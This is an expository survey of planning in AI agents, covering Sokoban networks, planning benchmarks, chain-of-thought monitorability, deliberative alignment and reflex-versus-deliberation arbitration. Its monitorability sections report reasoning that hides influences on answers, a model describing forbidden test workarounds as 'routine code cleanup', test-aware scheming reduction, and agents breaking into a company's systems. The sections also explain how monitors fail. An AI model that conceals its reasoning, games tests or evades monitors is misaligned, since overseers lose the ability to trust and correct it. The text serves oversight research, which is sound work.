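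The objection has little force against the Sokoban work, because every search program consists of simple operations that amount to search only in combination. The network builds possible sequences of pushes, drops those that run into obstacles, chooses between the rest and acts on the result. The edits show that the plans influence its moves, and Taufeeque and colleagues' account of the filters explains how the network evaluates plans, which Bush and colleagues could only illustrate. The case for chess depends more on Cruz's evidence that the network considers several lines. Nobody has yet shown that a network compares alternatives when writing verse.

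The sceptic's doubts about generality are better supported. The Sokoban planner draws routes on a grid, and nothing suggests that the network could use it to schedule deliveries. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small maze game, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The theorem about general agents and world models doesn't settle this either.

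### Does planning grow out of reflexes?

Contributors to online AI safety forums disagree about how far these results extend. Many assume that training turns simple reflexes into broader heuristics, and heuristics into a general planning algorithm. One contributor argues that this does not happen even in people. On this account, someone who orders a cake today to eat next week is following a habit learned from others, not planning with a model of the world. The reward comes a week after the order, and that delay makes it hard to learn the connection from reward. If planning is a set of separate, socially learned habits, there is less reason to fear that a network will develop a powerful hidden planner.

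This argument relies mostly on introspection, which is poor evidence about how the brain works. The Sokoban network is a counterexample to any general claim that planning needs social learning, since it learned to plan from reward alone, with nobody to imitate. It doesn't show that people learn to plan in the same way, or that narrow planners become general ones. Language models complicate the question, because they learn from text in which people describe their plans and may pick up the habit of planning directly from it.

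Another exchange concerns a company that leaves planning out of its code and concludes that its system can't carry out a long deception. One participant suspects the conclusion would usually be right, because a system would need a planner written by people to become that dangerous. Another expects learned planners to outperform hand-written ones eventually. They also discuss a middle case where designers choose a network structure that makes planning easy to learn without requiring it. The DRC, with its repeated steps and grid of memory, is arguably an example.

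The evidence shows that a developer cannot rule out planning in an agent by pointing out that nobody gave it a planner. It does not show who is right about dangerous systems. Hanna and Ameisen warn that unspoken planning could let a language model scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output. Choosing "an" before "accountant" is far from scheming, but the ability to plan grew with model size in their tests, and the models they tested are small by the standards of 2026.

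As a simple first test, a developer can give the agent more time before it acts and see whether it does better. Improvement suggests that the agent may be planning, but a lack of improvement doesn't rule planning out, because a network may do all its planning in the time it normally has. Examining activations gives stronger evidence and could let people read and change a plan before the agent carries it out, as Bush and colleagues did. This is much harder in a language model than in a Sokoban network. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

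## Step-by-step reasoning in language models: what it adds and whether it can be overseen

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. These reasoning models seem to combine the benefits of deliberation with a record that anyone can read, whereas following a plan inside a Sokoban network requires probes or a close study of its channels. The written steps have made models much better at planning problems since 2024, but evidence has accumulated over the same period that the text can be a poor guide to what a model is doing.

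### How a model learns to reason in writing

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into a reasoning model, a developer typically gives it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and lets it write at length before answering. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of text that led to right answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's flagship model, models learn this way to refine their thinking, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

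If x is a problem, z a reasoning text and y an answer, the probability of that answer is

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where the sum covers every text the model might write. In practice the model writes one text and bases its answer on it. Training raises the probability of texts that make the right answer likely. A text earns its reward by helping, so it doesn't have to be a true account of how the model reached the answer.

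Writing also gives the model more computation. A model does a fixed amount of calculation, called a forward pass, for each token. If it answers at once, it has one pass to choose the first word of its answer. Writing 2,000 tokens first gives it 2,000 more passes, each of which can use the tokens already written.

Writing token by token creates a loop, which reasoning models depend on and early critics overlooked. In a blog post from the time of GPT-4, the writer Newport argued that language models could never truly plan because their design is static and cannot repeat a calculation. In one of his examples, GPT-4 was asked to change a single number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 so that the total becomes 106. It got this wrong, although replacing the 4 with a 6 is enough. A reader pointed out the loop in a reply.

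Such a text can be a form of planning if it compares courses of action, as in the earlier example of two ways to fix a program. Unlike MuZero, though, a reasoning model has no separate world model. The same network proposes a step and predicts its result, so one mistaken belief can make both wrong. It also has no search procedure to make it consider options it has neglected. It may never write down the best option, or may reject it for a bad reason. It can still weigh alternatives in writing before it commits to one, whereas a model that answers at once can weigh them only in its activations.

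### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University, became the best-known critic of the claim that language models can plan. He and his colleagues set out their case in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Its main points were these:

1. A language model spends the same computation on each token however hard the problem is, so it cannot be searching as a planner does.
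2. Its plans are approximate recollections of plans in its training text, adapted to the question.
3. It cannot reliably check plans either, so asking it to criticise its own work does not solve the problem.

Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a set of test problems that Kambhampati's group built from standard domains such as the blocks world. A program checks whether each plan works. Models of the GPT-4 generation solved only a minority of the small blocks problems, and almost none when the researchers replaced the names of the actions and relations with unrelated words. Renaming makes no difference to a symbolic planner, which uses only the actions' preconditions and effects, so the drop suggested that the models were relying on familiar words.

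Kambhampati proposed LLM-Modulo, a design in which a language model suggests a plan and external verifiers check it for unmet preconditions and missed goals. A program sends any faults back to the model, which tries again. A plan that passes is valid if the verifiers' description of the world is correct. The loop may run for a long time without producing a plan that passes.

### Planning results from newer models

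In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated this kind of test on much harder problems, generating 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from a 2023 planning competition. PlanBench's blocks problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 moves. The new ones have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps. The language models could not use tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, they replaced all the names with random strings.

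| Solver | Tasks solved out of 360, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Language models can now solve some planning problems unaided. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the planner that had won one of the competition's tracks. Kambhampati is still right that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, but a reasoning model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Gemini wrote more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

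His point about recollection is weaker now but still partly holds. Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognised the blocks world, Sokoban and two other domains from their structure alone, but never the remaining four. When the names changed, it solved seven fewer tasks in each group of four domains, so recognition doesn't explain most of its success. Weaker models still depend heavily on names. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, tested a language model on small blocks problems and changed the names gradually while keeping every solution the same. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no names changed to 40% with all of them changed. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more steps that were badly formed or impossible in the situation.

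The reasoning texts also show that in the blocks world, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required towers, which is close to the two-rule policy described earlier. Corrêa and colleagues report that the language models do best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In one such domain, Gemini solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In Sokoban, where a single push can make a level unsolvable, Gemini solved 15 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which involves planetary vehicles with limited resources, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Some of the gain probably comes from recalling or devising a general rule and carrying it out accurately over hundreds of steps, and less from searching among choices that interfere with one another.

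Kambhampati's proposal to use external verifiers has held up better than his prediction about the models' ability. Gemini failed to produce a valid plan for 115 of the 360 tasks, and Corrêa and colleagues identified these failures by running a verifier. Without one, a person would have to find the faults in a plan hundreds of steps long. Conventional planners are also worth keeping because they need fewer computing resources. They typically solved their tasks within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

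A planner still helps some models on PlanBench but not others. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares models working alone with the same models in a pipeline based on PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. With the pipeline, GPT-5-mini's average success rate rose from 76.6% to 91.6%. GPT-5.4 also improved substantially, reaching 100% on three of the four problem sets. Gemini-3-flash scored about 97% either way.

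### The same model with and without written steps

Training in reasoning probably explains much of the improvement from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, as Corrêa and colleagues suggest, but the two models also differ in other ways. A cleaner test is to compare the same model's answers with and without written reasoning beforehand.

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) compared open models from the Qwen and Gemma families with and without written reasoning. Three tasks were to identify a thyroid condition from a patient's record, choose among 48 illnesses after an interview, and guess an athlete's sport from facts such as height and country. Written reasoning greatly improved accuracy on all three. In a fourth task, each multiple-choice question came with a hint pointing to one answer. With reasoning, the Qwen models followed the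 hint much less often, while the Gemma models followed it less often or just as often.

On many other tasks the steps add little. In *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), Sprague and colleagues compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, using many published results and their own tests. Reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On a broad general-knowledge test, it made almost no difference unless the question or the answer contained an equals sign. This fits the idea that writing out steps gives a model room for intermediate results, which it doesn't need when it only has to recall a fact.

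Reasoning can also hurt performance. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu et al., 2024) tested models on tasks at which people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, such as recognising faces and learning from examples which strings of letters belong to an artificial language. On several of these tasks, the models did much worse with reasoning than without. Such judgements rely on many weak cues at once, and a model that writes down one simple rule may follow it and ignore the other cues. Both studies used models that are now two years old, so the size of the effects may have changed.

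Models can also do more than before without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models solve competition mathematics problems without writing any steps. It estimated how long a human would need for the problems that each model could solve with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. AISI warns that Astra's figure may be too high if some problems were in its training data. A model that needs fewer written steps is faster and cheaper to use, but harder to supervise by reading those steps.

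### Reading a plan before the model carries it out

The case for oversight by reading is simple. If an agent has to write its plan down before it acts, a person or a program can read the plan and stop it. Developers mostly use a monitor, which is another language model that reads the text and raises an alarm. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the argument into five conditions:

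1. The model has to write out its reasoning to do complex tasks.
2. The text is in language that people can read.
3. The text reflects the computation that produced the behaviour.
4. The monitor catches harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
5. Reading the text catches more than watching the model's actions would.

If one condition fails, the later ones are of little use. To stop a plan rather than just explain it afterwards, the monitor must also be running and must finish before the action does. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's view that its monitoring of written reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been switched on. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical, but it is consistent with tests in which monitors that read the reasoning did much better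 than monitors that were given only the actions.

### Whether the model needs the text

A model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced its answer. In several studies, a hint in the question changed the answer, but the reasoning seldom mentioned the hint. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) offers a reassuring explanation: a model can settle the answer to an easy question internally and then write a justification for it, but on a hard question it has to do the work in the text, where a monitor can see it.

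If this is right, AISI's measurement matters a great deal, because it implies that models can do many more tasks without writing out their reasoning. A change in network design could add to those tasks. Some research models carry out extra reasoning in their activations instead of in text. According to press reports, Astra uses a "looped" transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not fully confirmed the reports. The DRC network from the previous section loops in a similar way when it plays Sokoban. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

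Needing the text may not be enough, however. Bürger and colleagues tested Emmons's explanation by measuring how often a fact must have influenced a model and how often the model's reasoning used that fact. Let p₁ be the probability that a model reaches the right diagnosis when the patient's record includes the fact, and p₀ the probability when the researchers delete it. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the right answers that the fact can have influenced, on the assumption that the model reaches the answer without the fact's help no more often than p₀. Suppose that a model is right 50% of the time when the record gives the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. R is then 0.2, so the patient's sex contributed to at least a fifth of the right answers. If only 2% of the reasoning texts behind those answers use it as a reason, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2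 = 0.1, where 1 is the best possible.

To rule out justifications written after the fact, Bürger and colleagues looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without reasoning. On the thyroid task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of one model's correct answers, and an entry about the medicine thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The model's written reasoning almost never cited either as a reason.

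In a further experiment to see how the influence worked, the researchers took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, cut it off where the answer had settled, and then inserted the fact into the record. This moved the answer by only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, which the fact shifted in a direction the text did not explain.

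The tasks were harmless, and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the written reasoning becomes reliable again when a behaviour itself requires many consecutive steps. If they are right, a monitor has a good chance of catching an elaborate scheme, because the model would have to work it out in writing, but a poor chance of catching a bias that slightly affects every step.

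### Whether people can read it and believe it

Reinforcement learning rewards text for being useful, even if it isn't good English. Davies and Bearman cite work by Schoen and colleagues in which models use words in ways no human reader would expect. They also note that OpenAI added plain-language translations when it published excerpts of its agents' reasoning in one incident report. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors. Its writing is generally understandable, but more of its phrases have no clear meaning, and there are early signs that it becomes harder to follow in the later turns of a long task. The practical difficulty so far is moderate. Davies and Bearman propose that developers track legibility on a scale from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow).

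Readable text can still be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. Davies and Bearman distinguish three forms, each with its own test. The model may justify an answer after choosing it, which researchers can expose by adding a hint and checking whether the text mentions it. The model may need the extra forward passes but not the words, in which case altering the words will not reduce its accuracy. Or the exact wording may carry information that ordinary readers would miss, in which case paraphrasing the text will reduce accuracy. No leading developer reports a full set of such tests.

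### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed public measurements come from OpenAI. Its researchers' method appears in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A model does a task, a monitor answers a question about what the model did, and the researchers compare the monitor's answer with the truth. The score is

(share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of innocent cases it clears)

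A monitor that catches 80% of the cases where the behavior is present and clears 90% of those where it is absent scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0. In the original study, scores tended to rise as models wrote longer reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, released with the model in September, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. The system card attributes most of the drop in monitorability to Astra writing less reasoning, and more often writing none or almost none, which leaves the monitor without evidence. When both models write at length, most of the difference disappears.

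The exceptions are tests in which a patient's stated opinion shifts Astra's answers to health questions and tests in which the model may take destructive actions on a computer. Even in long texts, Astra gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale", which hid the influence of the researchers' change. Bürger and colleagues measured the same failure in far smaller models. Astra's actions alone were easier to judge than its predecessor's, but a monitor with access to everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

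OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as using only lower-case letters. A model that can shape its reasoning at will could in principle leave things out. Among texts of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking, a model from earlier the same year, 1.7%. OpenAI concedes that obeying a user's instruction is only a stand-in for what matters, which is whether a model with bad goals of its own would control its reasoning to avoid notice.

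The *Safety overview* qualifies these findings in two ways. In most of the tests where Astra escaped notice, researchers had told it to try. OpenAI also judges Astra to be better aligned than its predecessor, meaning it keeps more closely to what its developers intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra triggered about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour.

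The count of alarms is limited evidence of improvement, because alarms can fall when a model behaves better or when the monitor misses more. OpenAI's own results show that Astra is harder for monitors to judge. The company has other evidence, including tests that check what the model did, so Astra may well have improved. But as monitorability declines, developers have less reason to trust monitors as a measure of good behaviour. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It also says auditing has to go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

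Other companies report similar but milder concerns. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than past models but still legible. It also says the model is no better at controlling its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for length. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

Outsiders can check little of this, because they often cannot see the text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the original. During AISI's tests of Astra, even the summaries were missing for up to 80% of the steps in some long simulated cyberattacks. Companies have reasons to withhold the text, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving only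 qualified evaluators access to the text, along with enough detail about the model's design to tell whether it still needs to reason in writing.

### Refusing at once and reasoning about the rules

Safety training also involves a choice between reflex and deliberation. Developers first trained models on examples in which a harmful question is immediately followed by an apology and a refusal. This taught the models a reflex, in which a type of request triggers a type of opening.

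*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. Even a model without safety training tends to keep refusing once its reply begins with a refusal, so a model can score well on safety tests after learning little more than how to begin one. But if its reply to a harmful request starts out helpful, for whatever reason, the model has learned little that would make it switch to refusing.

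OpenAI's alternative is deliberative alignment, which Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). It works roughly like this:

1. The developer writes safety rules in plain language.
2. A reasoning model receives a request together with the relevant rules, and writes out how they apply before it answers.
3. A second model, which also has the rules, grades the results, and the developer keeps the good ones.
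4. The developer deletes the rules from the requests and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
5. Reinforcement learning, with a grader that can see the rules, improves the model's use of them.

Suppose someone asks how to silence a burglar alarm. A reflex that responds only to the topic will either refuse everyone who asks or help them all. A model that reasons can take into account that this person described a faulty sensor in their own house, and that the rules allow ordinary household advice.

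Guan, Joglekar and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 models, trained in this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training) better than the earlier GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. The benefit extended to languages and formats that the safety examples had not covered, as one would expect if the models were applying a rule rather than matching a pattern. However, OpenAI was testing its own models, and o1 differed from GPT-4o in more than its safety training.

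There is also evidence in favor of learned reflexes. Qi and colleagues trained models on replies that begin badly and then turn into a refusal, and the models became more robust without any written reasoning. The shallowness therefore came from the training examples, not from fast responding itself. Training against attacks also appears to work well. Astra withstood 99.79% of OpenAI's tests with malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside material, up from 96.23% with earlier training. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training against an automated attacker, but Astra also reasons about its rules, so the figures don't show how much the training and the reasoning each contributed.

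A model that weighs arguments can talk itself into a bad act, a danger that reflexes don't bring. Some of OpenAI's coding tests cannot be passed honestly. When Astra used a forbidden workaround in these tests, it often described the change as routine code cleanup, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI regards Astra's wording as consistent with more "motivated reasoning", but not necessarily as deliberate concealment. Davies and Bearman note that slanted reasoning can also mislead the monitor, even if the model isn't trying to deceive it. If a rule has exceptions, such a model can argue that one applies, and a persuasive argument reads the same whether or not it is sound.

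Tests on agents give deliberative alignment qualified support. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues taught two OpenAI models to reason about a rule against covert actions. The models then broke the rule far less often, but did not stop altogether. Their outputs also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. It is therefore less certain how the models would behave when they believed they were not being tested.

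An immediate refusal is quick, and overseers can easily check it against a list of requests, but it leaves no reasoning to inspect when it fails. Reasoning about rules produces a text they can inspect, which helps to the extent that the text is necessary, legible and faithful. The rules are still harder to change than a symbolic planner's goal. After deliberative alignment, the model relies on the policy it learned in training, so a developer who rewrites a rule has to retrain the model or include the new wording with each request.

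## How an agent chooses between reacting and deliberating

An agent that has both a reflex and a deliberator needs a way to decide which of them controls the next action, which is called arbitration. For example, a robot may need a reflex to dodge a chair but deliberation to find a route, and a language model may need to refuse some requests instantly but think about others. Brooks wired arbitration into his subsumption robots by having a higher layer's messages replace a lower layer's. MuZero largely avoids the problem by running the same number of simulations before every move in a game, however obvious the move. A more efficient agent would deliberate only when the expected benefit justified the extra computation.

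### The value of computation

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined when a computation is worth performing. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, the value of a computation is how much the agent can expect its decision to improve if it performs that computation and then continues optimally, minus the total cost of the computations involved. When no computation has a positive value, the agent should stop deliberating and take the action that looks best so far.

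With one reflex and one planner, the rule is short. If the reflex makes a mistake with probability r, the planner with probability p, a mistake costs L and planning costs C, then

value of planning = (r − p) × L − C

Suppose the reflex errs 10% of the time, the planner errs 2% of the time, and planning itself carries a loss of 0.5. If a mistake carries a loss of 10, planning reduces the expected loss from mistakes by 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, which is more than 0.5, so the agent should plan. If a mistake carries a loss of 5, the reduction is only 0.4, and the agent should act on its reflex. The two choices are equally good when a mistake carries a loss of 6.25. All the losses have to be in one unit, so a designer must decide, for example, how many seconds of delay are as bad as a broken cup.

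Most planners can also stop partway, so an agent must decide how long to plan. *Selecting Computations* (Hay et al., 2012) proves a limit for the case where every computation lowers utility by the same amount, c. The best policy performs at most V/c computations on average, where V is the expected benefit of knowing everything relevant to the choice. In the example where a mistake lowers utility by 10, perfect knowledge would improve on the reflex by 0.1 × 10 = 1 per decision. If each computation lowers utility by 0.5, the agent should therefore average no more than two.

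Finding the best sequence of computations is a hard planning problem. A common shortcut is to assume that the next computation will be the last, and perform it only if it is worth the time it takes. Hay and colleagues show that this "myopic" rule never continues when the best policy would stop, but it can stop too early. For example, suppose a robot can take its usual route or one that passes through two doors, each of which is open half the time. The second route saves four minutes if both doors are open and wastes ten if either is closed. Checking one door can't change the decision, because even if that door is open, the other is too likely to be closed. A robot following the myopic rule therefore checks neither. Checking the first door, and then the second if the first is open, would save a minute on average, not counting the time spent checking.

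*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that doing better than the myopic rule would require another layer of reasoning to decide how much to think about thinking, and so on. If the underlying planner is good, perfect arbitration may reach the same answer as no arbitration but use more computation in total. Practical agents therefore use rough rules, which engineers can write or the agent can learn.

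### Three layers of control

Roboticists developed the best-known set of written rules around 1990. Gat traces the problem they were solving to robots such as Tooth, completed in 1989, which collected styrofoam cups and brought them to a light. Tooth was very reliable, but its engineers had to rewrite its program to give it a different task. At least three groups, working more or less independently, solved this problem by connecting a reactive controller to a planner through a third component. The earliest description is in James Firby's 1989 thesis.

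Gat calls the three components the controller, the sequencer and the deliberator:

- The controller runs simple behaviours such as following a wall. It has to respond within a fixed short time, so it stores almost nothing.
- The sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller runs and with what settings. It remembers what has happened so far but doesn't search through possible futures.
- The deliberator does the slow work, including planning. The controller may change behaviours several times before the deliberator returns an answer.

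The division between reacting and deliberating depends on how quickly the surroundings change. A planner could run inside the controller if it were fast enough or the world changed slowly enough, but Gat found that planners of the time were too slow for realistic settings.

An agent doesn't need to estimate the value of computation if its fast layer runs all the time and passes any problem it can't handle to a higher layer. But each behaviour must be able to detect its own failures. Gat argues that engineers can't build behaviours that never fail on a real robot, but can aim for behaviours that detect every failure.

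One example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot with a ring of sonars that entered a 1993 contest. If an obstacle was on Alfred's left, the controller turned it right. If the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no basis for choosing a direction and left the choice to higher-level code, which turned the robot one way and then the other by larger and larger angles until it could move on.

In one event, Alfred was given a map of a maze but not its own location in it. The controller followed a wall while the sequencer recorded the turns, and the deliberator compared them with the map until only one position fitted. The deliberator then planned routes by exhaustive search, which was feasible because the maze was small. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event, although someone had to tell it when it was near the coffeepot it was looking for. One person wrote all the contest-specific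 code in three days.

Designers disagreed about which component should be in charge. In 3T, the deliberator gives the sequencer a plan to carry out. In Gat's design, ATLANTIS, the sequencer calls the deliberator when it needs an answer, so the sequencer chooses between reacting and deliberating.

### The Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

ERGO, a European project on autonomous controllers for space robots, reports that most autonomous space systems have used the three-layer design. The best-documented case is NASA's Remote Agent, which controlled the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for parts of one week in May 1999. Spacecraft normally follow detailed lists of timed commands from Earth, but the Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself.

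*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the main parts of Remote Agent. A planner scheduled activities with some flexibility in their timing. An executive broke each activity into commands and monitored the results. A diagnosis program called Livingstone worked out what had failed by comparing the spacecraft's readings with a model of its parts. The spacecraft's ordinary flight software passed the commands to the hardware.

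When something went wrong, the executive tried simple remedies first. *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, a public account by JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, gives the example of a camera that stops responding. The executive requests a quick fix from the diagnosis program, such as switching the camera off and on again. If that fails, it has the planner make a new plan that still meets the mission's goals. If the problem is too serious for that, the software waits for help from Earth. Nayak and colleagues add that the executive tried to put the spacecraft into a safe state while it waited for a new plan.

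Planning was slow enough to be a risk. The Remote Agent could use at most 45% of a 20 MHz processor, and late tests revealed cases in which the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in the time allowed. The team redesigned the scenario to avoid these cases. They calculated that the planner would still fail for about 0.5% of possible starting times, and prepared a procedure for those failures.

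The experiment began on the morning of 17 May, Pacific time. The team simulated a stuck camera switch, and the Remote Agent responded with a new plan, as intended. At about seven the next morning, the controllers realised that the agent had not commanded the ion engine to stop on schedule. The executive had stopped making progress, although the spacecraft was in no apparent danger. The controllers used low-level commands to find out more, then ended the run when about 70% of the experiment's objectives were complete.

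By late that afternoon, the team had found the cause. Two of the executive's processes were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. This could happen only if the processes ran in an unlucky order. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the deadlock had not occurred in more than 300 hours of system-level testing.

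Havelund's group had found an error of the same form in another part of the executive in 1997. They used a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of steps in a simplified version of the software. One process was meant to check for new events and go to sleep if there were none. If an event arrived after the check but before the process fell asleep, the process missed it. The fix was to make the check and the decision to sleep a single step that nothing could interrupt, a protection missing from the code that failed in flight.

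The engineers wrote a fix, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team instead designed a six-hour scenario covering the remaining objectives, tested it overnight, and ran it on Friday with the faulty code still in place. They judged that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in so short a run and prepared a procedure in case it did. The run met all the remaining objectives, even though an unrelated fault in supporting software gave the Remote Agent incorrect information about the engine's state.

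The episode is little evidence against planning, since the planner had worked correctly. The failure was in the executive, which should have detected the problem and requested help. Instead, people on Earth noticed that the engine was still running. They were able to take back control because the designers had made it possible for either the ground or the spacecraft's own fault-protection software to disable the whole Remote Agent with one command.

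### Habits and planning in the brain

Animals also seem to switch between stored responses and planning. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) proposed a rule for how the brain chooses between them, based partly on experiments with rats.

In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The researchers then make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill or pairing the food with illness. They give the rat the lever again but deliver no food. A moderately trained rat now presses much less, as expected if it considers what pressing leads to. An extensively trained rat presses about as often as before, which psychologists call a habit.

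Daw and colleagues explain this with two systems. One, which they associate with the prefrontal cortex, searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes. The other, which they associate with part of the striatum, a deeper brain structure, stores an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow each action in each situation. This estimate is a single number that does not record what the reward is, so it stays the same when the food loses its appeal.

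Each system also measures how uncertain its estimate is, and the less uncertain estimate determines the value of the action. Suppose the search puts the chance of reward at 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, and the stored estimate is 0.9 with a variance of 0.03. The brain would use 0.7 because its variance is lower, even though the other estimate is higher. Uncertainty here means not knowing the odds, so an animal that knows a lever delivers a reward exactly half the time has no uncertainty about the lever's value.

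The search is more reliable early in training because it makes better use of limited experience, with each new fact immediately affecting every plan that involves it. However, each step of search adds some error, whereas looking up a stored value does not. With enough practice, the stored value becomes more reliable than the search, especially for actions several steps from the reward. In simulations, this rule reproduced the change from planning to habit. It also reproduced the finding that rats continue to plan even after long training when they can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another, since they have less experience of each action.

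Unlike Russell and Wefald's rule, Daw and colleagues' rule compares only the accuracy of the two systems' answers and ignores the effort of finding them. In the simplest version, both systems produce an estimate before the comparison, so the brain saves no computation. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain could instead make the comparison at each stage of the search, to decide whether to look further or use a stored value.

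Later research suggests that the two systems are more integrated than the 2005 account assumed. In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors*, Daw, Dolan and colleagues scanned people's brains, expecting activity in one region of the striatum to reflect only stored values. The activity reflected both systems' predictions, in about the same proportions as the people's choices did.

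It is also unclear whether habits are stored values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* finds evidence that people use stored values but also plan with ready-made sequences of actions, as when someone decides to make coffee and then goes through the familiar steps without reconsidering each one. Habits may therefore include several processes.

Many of these studies use a "two-step task", in which a first choice usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice. If an unusual transition leads to a reward, a planner tends to change its first choice, because the other option normally leads to the rewarding place. A learner that relies on stored values tends to repeat the choice that preceded the reward. But the results depend heavily on the instructions people receive. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions*, a study of alcohol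 use disorder that used the task, acknowledges that people who misunderstand the instructions can appear to act from habit, and that simulated agents without a world model can sometimes appear to plan.

The arbiter is the least certain part of the theory. Experiments show that animals switch between the two kinds of control, but *Hierarchical Action Control* argues that nobody yet knows whether an arbiter regulates the two systems. An engineer who copies Daw's rule is therefore using a plausible but unconfirmed mechanism.

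### Training an agent to decide when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an arbiter. At each decision, it chose between a learned reflex and a planner that could look a short, medium or long way ahead. Each action took one unit of time and planning each step took another half unit, so a ten-step plan took five units to make and ten to carry out. The agent followed each plan to the end without checking whether it was still suitable.

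The reflex consisted of four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the problems in each task. The arbiter received the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, an uncertainty score calculated from the four networks' outputs, and a short history of these values. In the robot-arm task, for example, the score measured how much the networks disagreed about the movement. The arbiter received no direct observations of the surroundings, because with them it might have misjudged unfamiliar situations as the reflex did.

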